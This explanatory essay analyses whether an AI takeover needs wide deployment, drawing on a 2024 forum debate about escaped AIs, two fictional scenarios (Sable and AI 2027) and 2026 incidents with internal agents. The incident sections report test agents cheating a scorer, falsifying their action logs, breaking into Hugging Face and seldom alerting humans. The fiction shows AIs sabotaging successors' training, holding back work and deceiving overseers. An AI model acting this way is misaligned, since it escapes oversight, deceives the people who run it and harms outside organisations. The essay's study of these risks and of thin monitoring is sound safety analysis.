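Participants in a 2024 online debate had already distinguished an escaped AI's ability to survive from its power, although they disagreed about which mattered more. The debate began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety. "Adaptation" here means that an AI changes itself or its methods to survive.

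Segerie argued that an AI with both abilities would be past the point of no return. It could come back from any single copy that people missed, and the copies best at preserving themselves would last longest. He gave a 60% chance that this would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control if the AI could adapt fully. He thought the number of copies would probably level off and didn't expect the first such AI to kill everyone, but he was more afraid of the generation after it.

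One critic replied that the threat was overrated, at least for AI systems of roughly human ability. Such an AI would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to shut it down. To stay important, it would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend large sums, it would also have to fool the police and anyone else who might ask where the money came from. The critic worried more about the millions of AI systems that people would meanwhile be using on purpose, some of them for AI research. But he thought superintelligent systems could overcome all of these difficulties.

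Another commenter argued more narrowly that roughly human-level rogue AIs, in a world much like today's, might be hard to shut down completely even if the world made a concerted effort. He compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have often failed to eliminate despite spending heavily.

He didn't think rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's accelerators, or as much compute as a well-funded company, and he expected the world to shut them out of most of the supply. He also didn't claim that these skills alone made an AI a takeover risk. He thought an AI would probably pose that risk only if it had much greater abilities or many more resources, or if people had deployed it aggressively in key areas such as the military.

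The two positions are mostly compatible, since an AI can be impossible to eliminate and also too small to matter, as some computer viruses are. So the defender's claim gives Karnofsky less support than it seems to. It supports the idea that an escaped AI could survive, but not that it would grow large enough to matter. And Karnofsky's story with few AIs is not supposed to need the defender's last condition, aggressive deployment in key areas.

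METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, went further than the defender did. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it found no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, and thought they might do as much work as millions of people. But multiplying on that scale could still be unlikely if the agents had to overcome many smaller barriers.

Much depends on whether an escaped AI could keep up with new models. The critic thought the argument from natural selection among the copies was weak, and Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. He expected much of the improvement to come from outside, as open-source programmers found more efficient ways to run AI models. Another commenter suggested that a good hacker could steal the laboratories' advances instead of matching them. Theft would remove the need for research, but the AI would still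 need computing power to run the stolen model, and the newest models usually need the most.

The critic also assumed that humans would react. One participant saw only about a 60% chance that humanity would hunt down every autonomous AI, and knew of no law in any country against an AI that ran itself and otherwise obeyed the law. If the escaped AIs behaved like small companies and caused no obvious trouble, governments might leave them alone for years. The critic replied that this depends on scale, since an operation that uses millions of dollars' worth of compute can attract the attention of many authorities.

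### From 8 accelerators to a million

Suppose that an escaped AI starts with a single machine containing 8 accelerators and doubles its hardware repeatedly. After *n* doublings it has:

8 × 2ⁿ accelerators

An AI that started with eight accelerators would have just over a million after 17 doublings. That would take 17 months at one doubling a month, or just over four years at one a quarter. If each accelerator can run one to six copies of the AI, a million could support one to six million human-level workers. That is about the workforce of a small country, and less than 0.1% of the world's eight billion people.

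An escaped AI may need more than eight accelerators to start. A rough estimate from the 2024 debate is that a very large future model would have to be split across about 20 machines, or 160 accelerators. Starting with 160 would leave the AI about four fewer doublings to complete, but acquiring the first 160 would be much harder than acquiring eight.

The early doublings are cheap. Segerie used $1 an hour as an example rental price for an accelerator. At that price, 8 accelerators cost about $5,800 a month, which one skilled worker could earn. A million cost about $730 million a month, or nearly $9 billion a year. The last doubling would mean finding more than 500,000 accelerators in a month, when most are already in use. By then, the AI could no longer look like a freelance programmer, as it had at the start, and would have to look like one of the largest technology companies in the world.

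By Epoch AI's estimates, a million accelerators would also be between 6% and 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even the defender in the 2024 debate declined to claim 5%.

An escaped AI might also earn too little to keep growing. One commenter pointed out that if it supported itself by selling its work, competition from ordinary companies' AI could leave it with no money to pay for growth, although this would matter less in a world with few AIs. The AI could steal to make up the difference, but theft on that scale would give many people a reason to investigate.

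Humans can stop the growth without finding every copy. If they shut down a quarter of the AI's hardware each month, an AI that would otherwise double monthly grows by only 50% a month, and takes 29 months instead of 17 to reach a million. If they shut down half, it doesn't grow at all. An AI that doubles once a quarter stops growing if humans shut down about a fifth of its hardware each month. Getting rid of every copy is much harder, so the AI could stay small, as the critic argues, even if nobody could eliminate it, as the defender argues.

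### How a slowdown would change the race

Other people's compute would also grow while the escaped AI gathered its own. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The table compares the compute the escaped AI would have when it passed one million accelerators with that of a developer that started with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100s. The bottom row assumes that the developer's compute grows at OpenAI's recent rate.

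| Growth of the developer's compute | AI doubles monthly (17 months) | AI doubles quarterly (51 months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Doubles every year | 23% | 3% |
| Quadruples every year | 8% | 0.2% |

It is hard to imagine the developer quadrupling its compute every year for another four years, because it would end up with over 600 million H100s. But whatever the developer's growth rate, the escaped AI's compute grows relative to the developer's only if it doubles faster. A developer that quadruples its compute every year doubles it every six months, so an escaped AI that took longer than six months to double its own would keep falling further behind.

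A slowdown in lawful AI would help a slow-growing escaped AI catch up much more than a fast-growing one. An AI that doubles its computing power every quarter needs almost nine years to catch up with the developer if the developer keeps quadrupling its own every year, but about four and a half if the developer stops growing. For an AI that doubles every month, a halt shortens the time only from about 21 months to 18.

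The same is true of research. If the laboratories stopped training better models, an escaped AI would no longer have to match their progress to avoid becoming obsolete. It could keep improving itself with a small amount of compute and might eventually overtake them. Several people in the 2024 debate took this possibility seriously, including some who thought the threat weak in other circumstances. It complicates the case for slowing AI down to make it safer, and gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a cautious world might be more exposed.

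The critic answered that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also severely restrict escaped AIs. If governments tracked accelerators to enforce a limit on the laboratories, they would be more likely to notice any that were unaccounted for. Another participant agreed that this would reduce the risk but doubted that it would eliminate it, because laboratories have human employees who make them comparatively easy to find and regulate, while an escaped AI has none. He guessed that fairly powerful escaped AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

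Who is right probably depends on the kind of slowdown. If a few companies only promised not to train larger models, accelerators would still be on open sale, and the escaped AI would be the only one still racing. An agreement that covered the chips would slow both the laboratories and the escaped AI, although a country that stayed outside it could weaken it a great deal. The 60% in the top row of the table is based on the assumption that nobody interferes with the AI's supply. If the agreement also helped the authorities find half of the AI's hardware every month, an AI that would otherwise double its hardware monthly would still have 8 accelerators after 17 months.

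## Two scenarios that begin inside one company: Sable and AI 2027

An AI system that stayed in its developer's data centres would avoid many of the difficulties an escaped one would face, because it would already have some of the best hardware in the world. Two detailed stories from 2025 begin with such a system. One is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everybody. The other is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in story form whose lead author used to work at OpenAI. In both, an AI system turns against its developer before any customer has used it, and humanity dies out.

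Scenarios like these show what their authors find coherent, but they aren't evidence that the events will happen. Detail can mislead, because each added event makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as told. The stories are useful here because writing them required deciding, at every step, what the AI system was connected to and what it still couldn't do.

### Sable before its release

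In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic has just trained an AI system named Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of Sable, which has a long-term memory, does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 accelerators for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. If each accelerator equals an H100, that is about a ninth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

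In those sixteen hours, Sable produces over a trillion units of thought. If each unit equaled one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable to 200,000 brains that share their memories, so it makes more sense to count it as one system than as 200,000 copies. It works on one task inside one company, with no users and no physical equipment, so its deployment is about as narrow as that of the system for transcribing old military files.

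Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, has a smaller AI watching it, and plans to release only a much weaker version. These precautions fail because Sable gradually starts to reason in a way they don't cover and concludes that it would do better with more intelligence and less supervision.

Sable's first act against Galvanic is to influence its own training. It expects the company to train it further on its answers, so it works in a way that will make later versions share its aims. It solves a few of the problems but leaves the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, because a solution would attract attention. At this point Sable has some influence over what Galvanic builds next, but no money, human helpers or hardware of its own.

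### How Sable gains resources

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the rest of the plot. Galvanic releases the weaker version to consumers, and it still has Sable's aims. The least supervised copies contact each other. Some steal Sable's weights from Galvanic, while others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers to run a large, unsupervised copy. Sable also has human helpers, some of whom think it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. The plot is close to Karnofsky's story with few AIs, which also includes human helpers.

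Sable gets out through Galvanic's consumer product, so public release helps it escape, even though its strength comes from elsewhere. If Galvanic had kept every version in-house, Sable would have needed another way out.

Sable also keeps some control over Galvanic, the company it came from. When Galvanic makes a small version called Sable-mini, copies of Sable break in and replace it with one of their own design. Sable sabotages other AI companies as well. An ordinary escaped AI would probably fall behind the leading laboratories, but Sable avoids this by making sure the leading laboratory keeps building Sable.

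Sable can't kill all humans yet, because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It also avoids making itself much more intelligent, because it can't be sure that a smarter version would share its goals. Solving that problem would take more compute than it can steal or rent.

Sable gets the compute by making humans want to deploy it. It releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but gives people cancer a month later. Humans give Sable huge amounts of compute to look for cures, and they put barely supervised AI to work across the economy to make up for lost production. The virus keeps mutating, so they can't stop. Eventually Sable has enough hardware to solve its own problem, becomes far more intelligent, and acquires robots or more advanced technology that can replace human workers. It then either kills humans directly or expands its industry until they die as a side effect.

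Wide deployment therefore comes long after Sable has turned against humans but before the story ends, and Sable causes it deliberately. The story supports the view that an AI would need to be widely used before it could take over, but not the hope that deploying AI cautiously would keep people safe, since the people in the story abandon caution as soon as they are desperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the wide deployment was necessary. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from Sable's first hours to its final victory, but they thought readers would find this less plausible.

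They defend the idea of a sudden jump by pointing out that the world learned of the atomic bomb from the news of 6 August 1945. The bomb does show that a secret project can surprise outsiders, but it took years of work and enormous factories to build, so it is poor evidence that an AI could win by thought alone.

### Ability in place of numbers and position

The faster version depends on Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system much better than humans at the right things could make up for having few copies and no position in society. Cold Takes summarises his list of these abilities, which he calls "cognitive superpowers".

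Each ability could replace something that a weaker system would need people to give it. A system that could hack into software across the world wouldn't need anyone to grant it access. If it could make money quickly, it wouldn't need a role in the economy, and if it could manipulate people, it could use their authority without having its own. Better planning would help it avoid attempts that humans might detect and stop. The most important ability is AI research, because a system that could design better AI might gain the other abilities even if it started without them.

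The argument is stronger for things an AI can get through a computer than for physical things. Sable can design a disease, but for most of the story it depends on people to keep the power on. Yudkowsky and Soares end this dependence by giving it either automated factories with android workers or nanotechnology, whichever comes first. The faster version of the plot is plausible only if Sable could get one of these quickly.

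Karnofsky's AI systems have no such superpowers and have to rely on their numbers instead. Sable is somewhere in between, clever enough to escape but not to win without help. How much deployment a takeover would need therefore depends partly on how capable the AI is when it first acts, and there is probably no single answer for all AI systems.

### Objections to the Sable story

Alexander liked the book but not this part. He mainly objects to Sable's ability to become much more intelligent by running on more machines at once. He compares this ability to a deus ex machina and doesn't think anything like it exists. It lets one AI go from safe to dangerous almost overnight, whereas more moderate worriers, including Alexander, expect many competing AIs to improve gradually over years.

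If AI improves gradually, companies will have years to put weaker systems to use, and AI will probably be widely deployed before any system is capable of a takeover. If AI improves suddenly, the only system capable of a takeover may be one that has never been deployed outside the company that built it. People who disagree about whether a takeover would need wide deployment may really be disagreeing about how suddenly AI will improve.

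AI in Context, the video programme behind 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, retold the story without the special technique. Its Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of current models, runs as many separate copies and reasons in ordinary tokens. AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a risky situation. This version avoids the complaint that the plot relies on an invention, but Alexander's doubt about suddenness remains, because existing technology could improve slowly enough for people to notice the danger.

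Alexander also found the plot needlessly dramatic. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. Companies now routinely connect AI systems to the internet, and Alexander expects investors to compete to build automated factories for them. He thinks Sable wouldn't need a pandemic to get humans to deploy it, because they would do so anyway for commercial reasons. He had worked on *AI 2027*, which takes this approach, so his preference isn't surprising.

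In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted to give Sable a challenge so that readers wouldn't think it succeeded only because the book was cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless companies to be much worse than Galvanic. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they respond to the opposite complaint by saying that more care would only have postponed the escape until an even smarter AI managed it.

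The second reply assumes that people wouldn't use the extra time well. If they learned how to control AI systems in a few more years, the delay might change the ending. The reply also makes the story hard to argue against, because Yudkowsky and Soares can answer any added precaution by making the AI cleverer.

The magazine editor Clara Collier was harsher than Alexander. Her review for Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Readers who discussed the review on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the Sable story doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, because Sable considers one and decides it is still too risky. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, agrees that details matter but praises Alexander for questioning them without losing sight of the larger argument.

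The LessWrong readers are right about how Sable grows. But according to Alexander, Sable does leap to superintelligence before the end, so the story still includes an intelligence explosion, but a late one.

### The workforce inside OpenBrain

The company in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of its competitors and uses AI mainly to speed up its own research. By January 2027 it has a system called Agent-2, which its safety team thinks could escape and copy itself onto other servers if it tried. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, along with spies who help China steal it in February.

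AI is already widely used in this scenario. OpenBrain has released the earlier Agent-1, other companies sell similar systems, and in July 2027 the public gets Agent-3-mini, a cheap version of a stronger model. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Only the most capable system is narrowly deployed, so a survey of AI adoption would find widespread use without revealing that this system existed.

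In March 2027, OpenBrain internally runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. They make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments also take compute and each extra coder adds less than the one before.

In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, running at about 50 times human speed, and its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. The sums are:

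200,000 copies × 30 = 6 million human-speed thinkers

300,000 copies × 50 = 15 million human-speed thinkers

The amount of thinking has grown 2.5-fold, but the rate of progress has grown more than 12-fold. Most of the difference comes from better research, since a single copy of Agent-4 is already a better AI researcher than any human. This is Bostrom's argument with guessed numbers added.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, which OpenBrain could check only in a few areas. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it sees the company's rules as an annoyance. It also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, so it has about as much access and as many permissions as a company can give, even though it has no customers.

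### Why Agent-4 stays where it is

Unlike Sable, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that somebody would probably notice an escape eventually, and that the risk would outweigh the benefits. If Agent-4 stays and appears trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design the next system, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to give it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

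The note also lists reasons why an AI might escape after all. It might find it too hard to pass its goals to a successor. The penalty for getting caught might be mild, because a company in a race would be reluctant to stop for long. Copies outside the data centre could act faster, without waiting for human approval.

Sable waited because it is difficult for it to pass on its goals, and this difficulty explains much of the difference between the two stories. Sable doesn't have enough compute to solve the problem, so it has to get more from the outside world. Agent-4 solves it inside OpenBrain in about a month. At 60 times human speed, a month gives each of its 300,000 copies five years of working time, while OpenBrain has about ten human researchers on the same kind of problem. If the problem is harder than Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose, Agent-4 might have to behave more like Sable and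 would need the outside world much sooner.

OpenBrain's safety researchers find that Agent-4 seems to be holding back on some of their work and thinks about takeover when it has no reason to. A whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, and China's leading company is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

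Two changed votes would have reversed the decision. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, which starts from this decision, OpenBrain slows down and builds a safer model whose reasoning humans can follow, and people keep control of AI. So in October 2027 the outcome still depends on ten people, and Agent-4 cannot force it.

Both endings depend on the assumption that Agent-3 and its successors reason in a numerical form that humans can't read, much as Sable does. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more optimistic.

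### From one company to the robot factories

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies of Agent-5 to work internally in November 2027. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it makes sure the committee sees only favorable evidence about its reliability. In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get access, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. *AI 2027* describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

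Agent-5 could attempt a coup at this point, but humans could probably still switch it off if they tried, and they have far more physical power, including nuclear weapons. It chooses to wait, because it might lose everything if a coup failed and would lose almost nothing by delaying a few years.

During 2028, OpenBrain's AI becomes widely deployed. OpenBrain releases it to the public, and it starts to transform the economy. It persuades the American armed forces that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans and manages the building of new factories. Humans do much of the construction at first, following instructions they receive through phones and glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

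In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. The new system serves the two AIs, though the governments believe it will serve humanity. By then everyone knows that humans would lose if the AIs turned on them. In mid-2030, when humans get in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

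Humans give Agent-5 nearly everything it needs. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. It succeeds because its advice is good, its products make money and a rival country is close behind. Each step is therefore easier to believe than Sable's pandemic, but the plot depends on many people with different interests all deciding to continue.

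### Objections to its speed

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, also on Astral Codex Ten, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect. A shortage of compute would stop AI from improving too quickly, and regulation and the time needed to build factories would stop it from changing the economy too quickly. They think AI would instead improve a little, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and repeat this cycle over decades.

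*AI 2027* disputes the first bottleneck. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute, account for about half of AI progress since 2020. If AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress enough, a system like Agent-5 could exist before the economy had changed much. If the sceptics are right, AI will already be widely used by the time any system is that capable. As with Sable, how widely AI is deployed at the start depends on how fast its abilities grow.

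The second bottleneck affects the later part of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the two countries convert their factories about five times as fast as the United States and others did in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain. If the conversion took decades instead, Agent-5 would depend on human workers for much longer and would have to keep their trust throughout.

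In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the forecast's early predictions with events and estimated in February 2026 that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. For example, they had expected AI systems to score 85% on a well-known test of software skills by mid-2025, but progress on it was surprisingly slow. Their estimate ranged from 58% to 66% when they combined categories of predictions. The individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider a worse measure.

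The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later suggested that the grade might be too harsh on how much AI was speeding up research. The forecasters had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, so the change during the year looked smaller than it was.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same steps would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which would move the steps to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. When they published the story, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians were later.

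The grade is evidence about the speed of AI progress, but almost no evidence about takeover, because it covers 2025, before Agent-4 appears in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends, and they warn that their later forecasts are much less certain. They compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Even a perfect grade for 2025 would not show that such an AI would deceive its developer or that officials would trust it.

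A slower pace could still change how widely AI is deployed when the danger begins. If getting from automated coding to superintelligence took two years instead of one, competitors would have longer to catch up, and OpenBrain would have more reason to release systems it would otherwise have kept internal. More of the world would then be using strong AI before any system could do what Agent-5 does.

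### Whether AI 2027 supports both sides

The table compares the two stories at each stage.

| Stage | Sable: deployment | Sable: still lacks | *AI 2027*: deployment | *AI 2027*: still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One system on 200,000 accelerators in one company | Money, helpers and hardware of its own | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in one company | A successor with its goals, and power outside the company |
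| Growth | A consumer product and hidden copies, then emergency use across the economy | Compute to improve itself safely, and machines to replace human workers | Agent-5 in one company, then among officials, the public and the armed forces | Robots, factories and weapons |
| Overpowering | The whole economy | Nothing essential | Robot factories around the world | Nothing essential |

In both stories AI is narrowly deployed at the start and widely deployed at the end, so people on either side of the argument can find support in them. This is clearest in *AI 2027*, which dates the loss of control to December 2027. At that point Agent-5 works for one company and talks to a small number of powerful people. The public can't use it, and it has no robots. Someone who thinks a takeover doesn't need wide deployment can say that humanity has already lost. The other side can reply that Agent-5 couldn't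 yet win a fight, and needs two more years and an enormous industrial build-up first.

After the December date, humans are very unlikely to try to stop Agent-5. An attempt would fail only from a later point, some time in 2028 or 2029, when Agent-5 has weapons and factories. Only this later point belongs to the overpowering stage. *AI 2027* is therefore a fictional counterexample to the claim that a takeover can't start before AI is in wide use, but it is consistent with the claim that a takeover can't succeed before then.

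For more than a year, humans in the story could probably still win but don't try. They could keep Agent-5 out of the armed forces or refuse to build the factories, and it would have no way to replace what they withheld. But the officials who would have to refuse already rely on Agent-5 for advice. They got access to it while its deployment was still narrow, about six months before the public did.

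## The 2026 incidents with AI agents inside their developers

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company that hands most of its research to AI agents the public can't use. By late 2026, real companies had handed some of their research to such agents, and some of the agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. None of these incidents was close to a takeover, but they are the best evidence so far on whether AI must be widely deployed to do harm outside the company that built it.

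### How much work companies give to internal agents

By Anthropic's count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other company figures for Apollo Research. Anthropic's AI, Claude, now writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a human works.

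Anthropic also rates how independently its agents work, because the amount of code doesn't show who makes the decisions. It says AI "leads" a task when agents complete most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still choose the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model. In one Anthropic project, however, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

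People review very little of this activity for signs of danger. At Anthropic, AI monitors check the records of what agents do and flag about 100,000 of them a week, which is one or two in every thousand. Human reviewers look at about 50 of those. At two flags per thousand, the sums are:

100,000 flagged records ÷ 0.002 = 50 million records a week

50 reviewed records ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

At one flag per thousand, the total doubles, so the reviewed share halves. Pistillo and colleagues use a much more cautious figure of less than 0.01%, because Anthropic doesn't publish the total and its numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions go to a person for review.

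These percentages make oversight look somewhat weaker than it is, because the reviewers choose from the most suspicious cases and other employees see agents' work whenever they use it. A better measure would be how many deliberately planted faults people catch, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

Even so, at 50 records a week, reviewers would need almost two years to get through an incident that produced 5,000 flags. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but agents work quickly in the meantime. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, yet OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision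 impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### How a misaligned agent could affect its successors

Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies could set off a "misalignment cycle" by giving agents this much of their research. Developers can't guarantee that an agent has the goals they intended, and tests may not reveal unintended goals, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned. A company could therefore give research work to a misaligned agent without knowing.

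That agent could then interfere with the training of the next model, for example by corrupting the data, and sabotage the tests that would have shown its faults. If the next model was misaligned too, it would take over the same work with greater abilities, and the company would have even more trouble checking what it did. Agent-4 does something similar in *AI 2027*. Pistillo and colleagues don't think the danger depends on an intelligence explosion, and they expect it could begin with existing agents.

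The weak point is the step from one model to the next. An agent that cheats on tests because cheating has worked before has no obvious reason to want its successor to cheat too. To pass on its goals deliberately, it would need goals that outlast its current task and enough skill to change a training process that many people and other agents are also working on. Faults can also persist unintentionally if the company keeps rewarding the same bad behaviour. That would still be dangerous, but a developer that found the cause could fix it without an AI trying to prevent the fix.

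### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to produce a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

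Most of the agents in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its employees used. The others ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one customers could use. Strictly speaking, none of these agents was deployed, since they were taking a test rather than doing real work.

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be highly persistent, so its agents rarely gave up and often looked for another way to pass. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place on a shared internal service where it could leave messages for other agents. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages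 and files.

Those totals come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication.

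Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got each answer and disqualify them, so they began large joint projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small trials.

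The agents turned to Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for developers, because they thought its files might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with the rest. The agents got into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 machines, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. Platformer pointed out that none of this helped them, because the scorer never made the check they anticipated.

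The breach also gives some evidence on whether AI systems would keep each other in check. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them soon joined in, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Platformer reported that METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered telling a human. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and nearly all of them acted the same way, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on copies of a model to report each other.

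But those 533 agents were a biased sample, because they had all chosen to stay on a message board they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most took no part. Many probably never found the board, so it is unclear how many would have refused.

### How the companies found out

OpenAI had some warning. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and one of its teams noticed some of this and also saw agents using the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the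 internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The managers responsible for incidents didn't understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its tests, and a day later it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the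 same incident.

Published accounts give different dates for the breach because they cover different periods. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The two extra days probably cover the agents' preparations. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts the five days between the two companies' public statements.

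| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first request to other agents |
| 8 July | Agents taking the test reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and expand their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
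| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. It then deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

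### How much of OpenAI's computing the agents controlled

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger claim at a conference in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he said the agents that broke into Hugging Face then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well", and that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own compute to them.

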